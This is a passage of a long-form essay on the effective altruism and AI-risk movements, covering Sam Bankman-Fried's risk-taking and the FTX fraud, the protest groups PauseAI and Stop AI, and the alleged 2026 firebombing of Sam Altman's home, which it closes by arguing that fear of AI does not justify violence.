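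The movement has never set a limit on effort as clear as its limit on money. Donors who pledge a tenth of their income know when they have given what they promised, but a researcher who has worked eight hours has no similar standard for having done enough, and her colleagues may be working ten.

### Deference and a few funders

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had been close to the movement, argued in 2020 that its members agreed with one another too readily and deferred too much to a few prominent people. Such deference weakens the limits on sacrifice. Someone who adopts an admired person's estimate of when superintelligent AI will arrive may also copy that person's working hours instead of deciding for herself how much she owes.

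Concentrated funding makes the problem worse. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that effective altruists were giving about $420 million a year around 2020, about 60 per cent of it through Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky had led. A researcher who doubts her funder's priorities may have almost nowhere else to apply. She can see which projects get grants, so the funder doesn't have to threaten her.

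One critic feared that people working on AI would stop asking what does the most good. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agreed that there were "some concerning signs", though she had also met people who questioned the prevailing view. In 2022 the movement seemed to have found a second very large donor, which should have helped.

### Bankman-Fried's bet

In 2012, MacAskill suggested to Sam Bankman-Fried, a student who cared about animal welfare, that he could do more good by getting rich and giving the money away. Bankman-Fried became a trader, and in 2017 he founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with other effective altruists. He started his exchange, FTX, in 2019. He lived in the Bahamas with colleagues who shared his cause, worked very long hours and said he would give away nearly everything.

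The economist Tyler Cowen offered Sam Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet in January 2022, while recording the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). The bet had a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried accepted, provided the two Earths didn't affect each other. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, until nothing was left. Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

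He would almost certainly not have reached it:

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if he wins every time | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 per cent | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5 per cent | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | about a million | 1.49 |

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so someone who cares only about expected value always has a reason to play again. But that value comes entirely from the chance that he wins every round, which shrinks as he keeps playing, and if he never stops, he is certain to lose everything.

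Being indifferent to risk is sensible for a small donor. A large malaria charity can use her second $1,000 about as well as her first, so she does more good on average by taking a 51 per cent chance of giving $2,000 than by giving $1,000 for certain. The reasoning fails when the bet is a large part of all the money a cause has, because the best projects get funded first, so additional money does less good.

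Bankman-Fried applied the idea beyond thought experiments. In 2020 he wrote on Twitter that a standard formula for sizing bets was too cautious for him. At Cowen's odds, the formula gives a stake of 2 per cent of what you have. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among "the most and maybe least successful".

### What FTX spent on AI

FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and by that summer had committed about $132 million to causes that included AI safety and preventing pandemics. In September it took the unusual step of offering prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its position on AI. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues also put $500 million into the AI company Anthropic, nearly four times what the Future Fund had committed to all its causes.

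FTX collapsed that November, owing customers about $8 billion that it didn't have. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. People who had planned their next few years around those grants had to look for other work or apply to Open Philanthropy. *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned some of the movement's leaders about him years earlier, after a group of these colleagues left Alameda in 2018. Leaders who hoped he would fund much of their work had a strong reason to think well of him.

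In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He denied stealing and appealed. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the Anthropic shares that year at a profit, for about $1.3 billion. Kaplan refused to treat such gains as an excuse, comparing him to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins.

### Belief, philosophy or fraud

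The belief about AI explains the least about FTX. Bankman-Fried would have had reasons to want billions of dollars even if he had never heard of superintelligence. His best-known cause was preventing pandemics, and he had wanted to get rich to help animals before he invested in any AI company.

Utilitarian reasoning explains more. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his ethics, and that only producing the most good mattered. She was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her testimony fits what he had told Cowen when he had no reason to make himself sound reckless. Cowen (2024) drew attention to the judge's description of Bankman-Fried as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth" in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

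There is also evidence that he didn't mean it. Days after FTX failed, a reporter from *Vox* asked him in private messages whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, and he said a lot of it was. He later said he had been talking about corporate public relations.

The crime can be explained without effective altruism. When lenders wanted their money back in June 2022, Alameda had lost heavily and repaid them with FTX customers' deposits, while FTX told customers that their money was safe. Failing financiers have often done something similar. The founders of Celsius and Terraform Labs, two other cryptocurrency businesses that collapsed in 2022, both pleaded guilty to fraud, and neither was known as an effective altruist. According to Kaplan, customers' money also paid for political contributions and property in the Bahamas.

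The most likely explanation is that Bankman-Fried's philosophy led him to take risks most founders would refuse, and that when they failed, he covered the losses with customers' money, as fraudsters often do. His philosophy may also have made the theft easier to justify. Thousands of people have taken effective altruism's giving pledge and stolen nothing, but most of them never claimed not to care about the risk of ruin, and very few controlled other people's savings.

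Even someone who cares only about expected value should have refused a 51–49 bet. Its advantage disappears if losing does extra harm worth about 4 per cent of the stake (0.49 × 1.04 is about 0.51). FTX's failure froze the savings of customers who had never agreed to gamble and damaged the reputation of every cause Bankman-Fried had funded.

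## Protest, hunger strikes and the attack on Sam Altman's home

People who protest against AI companies argue that if a company's leaders think their product could kill us all, they have no right to build it without asking. This resembles the complaint of FTX's customers, but the protesters make it on behalf of everyone alive. Many of the protests have been organised by two groups, PauseAI, which campaigns within the law, and Stop AI, which uses civil disobedience, meaning that its members break a law openly and without violence, and accept the punishment. In April 2026 police arrested a man whom prosecutors accuse of trying to kill Sam Altman. He had visited both groups' online forums.

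### A split over tactics

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from technology, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

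PauseAI asks its volunteers to sign petitions, lobby politicians and join protests. PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by the evolutionary biologist Holly Elmore, also makes its own volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and avoid violence. It plans its protests with the authorities and turns away signs that someone might read as a threat, including any that show blood. At each protest, one volunteer makes sure the others don't block the pavement.

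Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, found this too restrictive. They wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence.

Stop AI is small. About 20 people came to a press conference it held outside San Francisco's City Hall in 2026. There are no reports that either group controls where its members live, whom they see or how they spend their money. Stop AI's members risk arrest, but anyone who doesn't want to can hold a sign instead or leave.

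### Hunger strikes

At the beginning of September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco that lasted about a month. A few days later, Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI, and Denys Sheremet began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi stopped for medical reasons after about a week, and Sheremet stopped after a little over two weeks.

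Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say publicly that it would stop releasing more powerful models if the other leading companies did the same. Companies usually answer calls to stop by saying that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Trazzi's request addressed that objection, because a promise that takes effect only when everyone makes it doesn't put anyone behind. Hassabis made no such promise during the strike. In an interview at Davos the following January, he said he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined in. That is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question, and nothing shows that the hunger strike influenced his answer.

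Reichstadter had made sacrifices for other causes before he went a month without food outside Anthropic. In 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. His belief in the danger from AI may explain why he protested outside Anthropic better than it explains why he was willing to go hungry.

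### Wynd Kaufmyn's week in jail

The same is true of Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher from Berkeley. She had already spent short periods in jail for protesting about nuclear weapons and foreign conflicts, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*.

On 22 February 2025, Kaufmyn and other members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that police told them they could carry on protesting if they moved a short distance to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and police arrested them.

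At her trial, Kaufmyn argued that she had broken the law out of necessity. In California this defence requires an emergency, no adequate lawful alternative, and an act that doesn't create a greater danger than the one it is meant to prevent. The defendant must also have reasonably believed that the act was necessary. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her about the dangers of AI. In June 2026 the jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours.

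Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "really disappointed in humans" and took it as a sign that the jurors hadn't understood the danger. But a juror could have agreed with everything Russell said and still thought that Kaufmyn had a lawful alternative a few steps away, or that locking one door on a Saturday would not prevent human extinction.

The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She can work off her fines with 128 hours of community service. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge had dismissed one of the four counts, interfering with a business, over free speech concerns (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). The district attorney's office still listed that count among the convictions.

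Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August. Supporters called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI, and one researcher compared her to Rosa Parks. She is more accurately described as the first to serve a sentence after a trial, because Reichstadter had been in the same city's jail the previous December, accused of breaking a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI. A week in jail also does less harm to a retired teacher than to a student who will need a visa or a security clearance. Younger people have taken similar risks, though. Four days before Kaufmyn reported to jail, police removed about 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

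Kaufmyn now wants to concentrate on City Hall rather than OpenAI, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". This brings her closer to what PauseAI has been doing all along.

### The disappearance of Sam Kirchner

According to a statement by Stop AI, Kirchner, one of its founders, assaulted a member in November 2025 who wouldn't give him access to the group's money. He also made remarks renouncing nonviolence, and the member feared he might get a weapon and use it on people who worked at AI companies.

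Stop AI blocked his access to the money, told the police about its fears and expelled him. Members met him later on the day of the assault, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to say so in public. They stayed in touch with him until the evening of 20 November. The next morning, they found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty, and they warned the security teams of the major AI companies.

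That same day, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors, take off their badges when they left and avoid wearing clothes with the company's logo, WIRED reported. A recording of police radio included an allegation that Kirchner might have bought weapons. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and hadn't believed he had a weapon. No attack followed. Goldman wrote in April 2026 that Kirchner, who has not publicly told his side of the story, was still missing.

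Stop AI responded better than most organisations with a founder in trouble. Within days, it put the safety of people it considered its opponents ahead of its own reputation. Its statement was less careful. In it, the group told Kirchner that he hadn't "yet crossed a line you can't come back from" and ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the EA Forum found the slogan badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people were afraid Kirchner would come and hurt them.

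After Stop AI expelled him, he had fewer people around him who believed in nonviolence and might have noticed if he was planning anything. The group could hardly have avoided this, and the rationalists had faced the same difficulty when they shut out Ziz LaSota.

### The attack of 10 April 2026

Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, lived in Spring, a suburb of Houston. He worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college. Prosecutors say he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, and that at about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. It set fire to the top of the driveway gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt, and officials haven't said whether Altman was at home.

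The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that police found the Texas man charged with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document under his own name. Prosecutors say he wrote in it that AI was about to cause human extinction and that people should kill the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. They also say he wrote that he had to act himself to show he meant it, because he was asking others to kill.

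He faces two sets of charges:

- Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts a Molotov cocktail as a firearm.
- State prosecutors brought eight charges, including attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Those carry from 19 years to life.

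Some reports made the case sound more settled than it was. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press report by Rodriguez (2026), *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*, left out that condition when it quoted him.

Moreno-Gama may also have had a helper, though the public evidence is thin. In June, police were looking for a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). She could have made that call without knowing about the firebomb. Two days after the attack, someone fired a shot from a car near Altman's house. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* treats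 this as a separate incident, and police arrested two other people for it.

### The defence, and the state of the case

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of inflating it to please a billionaire. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said she would have charged him the same way whoever the victim was.

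Ward's main argument concerns the defendant's mental health. She says that he is autistic, had no criminal record, and began seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack, after his mental health declined. His parents also said the problems had begun only recently. At a bail hearing a week after his plea, the prosecutor replied that he had spent weeks planning, and said he had rented a car, got a gun and ammunition, and driven from Texas. She also complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

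Careful planning doesn't rule out psychosis, since people can work methodically towards a goal based on a delusion. On 8 July, his lawyer said he had been acutely psychotic at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, though the defence wasn't yet asking for it. Diversion allows a California judge to suspend a case while the defendant is treated and later dismiss it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. News outlets don't seem to have reported what happened at that hearing.

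### What he had to do with the campaign groups

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), none of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the organisation and never came to an event. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator started deleting his messages, as they normally do with banned users, but stopped when others realised that investigators might need them.

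He introduced himself on Stop AI's forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Somebody told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again. KRDO reported that he also talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of *The Last Invention*, a podcast about AI. The phrase referred to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

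The groups' accounts of themselves are self-interested, but Goldman's reporting doesn't contradict them. The man posted only 34 messages in two years, and both times he came close to discussing violence, someone told him it wasn't allowed. The rules kept talk of violence off the forums but could not change his mind, and a moderator has little chance of doing so once a person stops posting.

His lawyer said that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger from AI (Newsday, 2026). If she is right, his beliefs about AI were much the same then as those prosecutors say he held when he attacked, and something else had changed.

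### Who is responsible

Within days, some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of what she calls AI panic, made this argument to Goldman in more detail. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence. But she thinks that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if it drives someone to extreme action. She believes young, anxious people looking for a purpose are the most at risk.

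Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, blames people who run or fund technology companies, who supply most of her examples of apocalyptic talk. They include Altman himself, who told a Senate hearing that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. She wants companies to be open about the risks but to stick to facts. Her account is fairer than blaming only the protesters, because if hearing that AI might kill everyone makes people dangerous, they are at least as likely to have heard it from a chief executive as from a protester.

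Weiss-Blatt may be right about the psychology. A person who becomes psychotic while reading about extinction every day could easily build a delusion around it, and might have done less harm with a different one. But her argument would apply just as well if the warnings were true. If engineers found that a dam was likely to fail and said so, and a frightened man from the valley below then attacked the dam's owner, the engineers would still have been right to warn people. Their warning should be judged by the state of the dam, and the attack is not evidence about that.

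Campaigners should still take care over how they describe the danger. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent shouldn't tell a crowd that they are all going to die. Speakers can also say what an ordinary person can usefully do, and avoid describing a few named executives as the only obstacle to humanity's safety. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell ordinary readers what they can do, but they can't honestly call the danger moderate because they don't believe it is.

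PauseAI goes further and argues that movements like it make violence less likely. It warns in its statement that without peaceful organisations, isolated and desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that their work gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, and it fits what is known of the Zizians, who became more isolated before the killings. But Kirchner had a peaceful outlet that he had helped to found, and he apparently concluded that it wasn't enough.

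### What so few cases can show

Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want to destroy technology by force with groups that want to regulate or pause it. He said the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, objected to how employers were introducing machines and turned to violence after nobody listened. He thinks ignoring people's concerns about AI could likewise lead a few people on the fringes to violence, and that it would be wrong to blame the violence on the existence of campaign groups.

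His view and Weiss-Blatt's lead to opposite advice, and there are too few cases to choose between them. Abrams describes a "real trend", but her main examples have little in common. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995 because he wanted to bring down industrial society as a whole. Abrams says LaSota embraced violence to stop AI, although nobody has shown that this was the motive for any of the Zizian killings. She also describes the charges against Moreno-Gama as established facts.

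That leaves one alleged attack by someone who feared extinction from AI in the three and a half years from PauseAI's founding to November 2026. With only one event, a standard statistical estimate of the rate ranges from about one attack in 140 years to about three every two years, so the attack could be a freak event or the first of many. Even a much better estimate wouldn't show the cause, because that requires comparing people who heard the warnings with similar people who did not. Most of what researchers have is the writings of people who became violent. Abrams also cites the survey of Americans who believe they are living in the end times, but hardly any of them have attacked anyone because of that belief.

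Some early coverage assumed it knew the attacker's motive. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported within two days that fear of extinction had probably driven him. That may be correct, but his psychiatric treatment was not yet publicly known.

### Why the belief does not justify violence

Even if superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, it doesn't follow that anyone should attack the people building it. Most of the campaigners believe the danger is roughly that great, and they have given several reasons against such attacks.

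One objection to violence is that it wouldn't work. Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban, and PauseAI wants governments to agree on a pause. Either would need support from legislators and voters in many countries, and killing an executive wouldn't win that support. The companies have thousands of employees and several rivals, so the work would continue, probably with more secrecy and less patience for critics. Elmore was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and when she landed, reporters wanted to ask her about the firebomb.

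I think campaigners should be careful about relying too much on the argument that violence backfires, because someone who opposes violence only for that reason would have to reconsider if a study found that it didn't. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people supported a moderate faction more when another faction of the same movement used radical tactics. Their subjects were reading descriptions of protests, so this is weak evidence about what a real killing would do.

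In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI wrote that such attacks work against its aims "but more to the point, they are morally wrong". It had already explained why in its statement on the day's events, saying that it exists because it believes everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family. PauseAI objects to AI companies because they expose people to a risk of death without their consent, and a person who throws a firebomb at a house does the same to everyone inside.

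If prosecutors are right about the attacker, he and the campaigners also disagree about what a sacrifice can prove. He allegedly thought he had to attack someone to show that he was sincere. Reichstadter showed his sincerity by going hungry and Kaufmyn by going to jail, and both made sure that they would bear most of the harm themselves. But sincerity only shows that a person believes what she says. Kaufmyn still had to persuade a jury that she was right to chain the door, and she failed.

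A desperate person might accept all of this and still make an exception for himself because he thinks time has run out. Yudkowsky's ethical injunctions are meant for that moment, and the campaign groups have turned the same idea into rules that members can't argue with at the time. PauseAI US has volunteers sign its rules in advance, when nobody is frightened or angry. Stop AI applied its rules to one of its co-founders.
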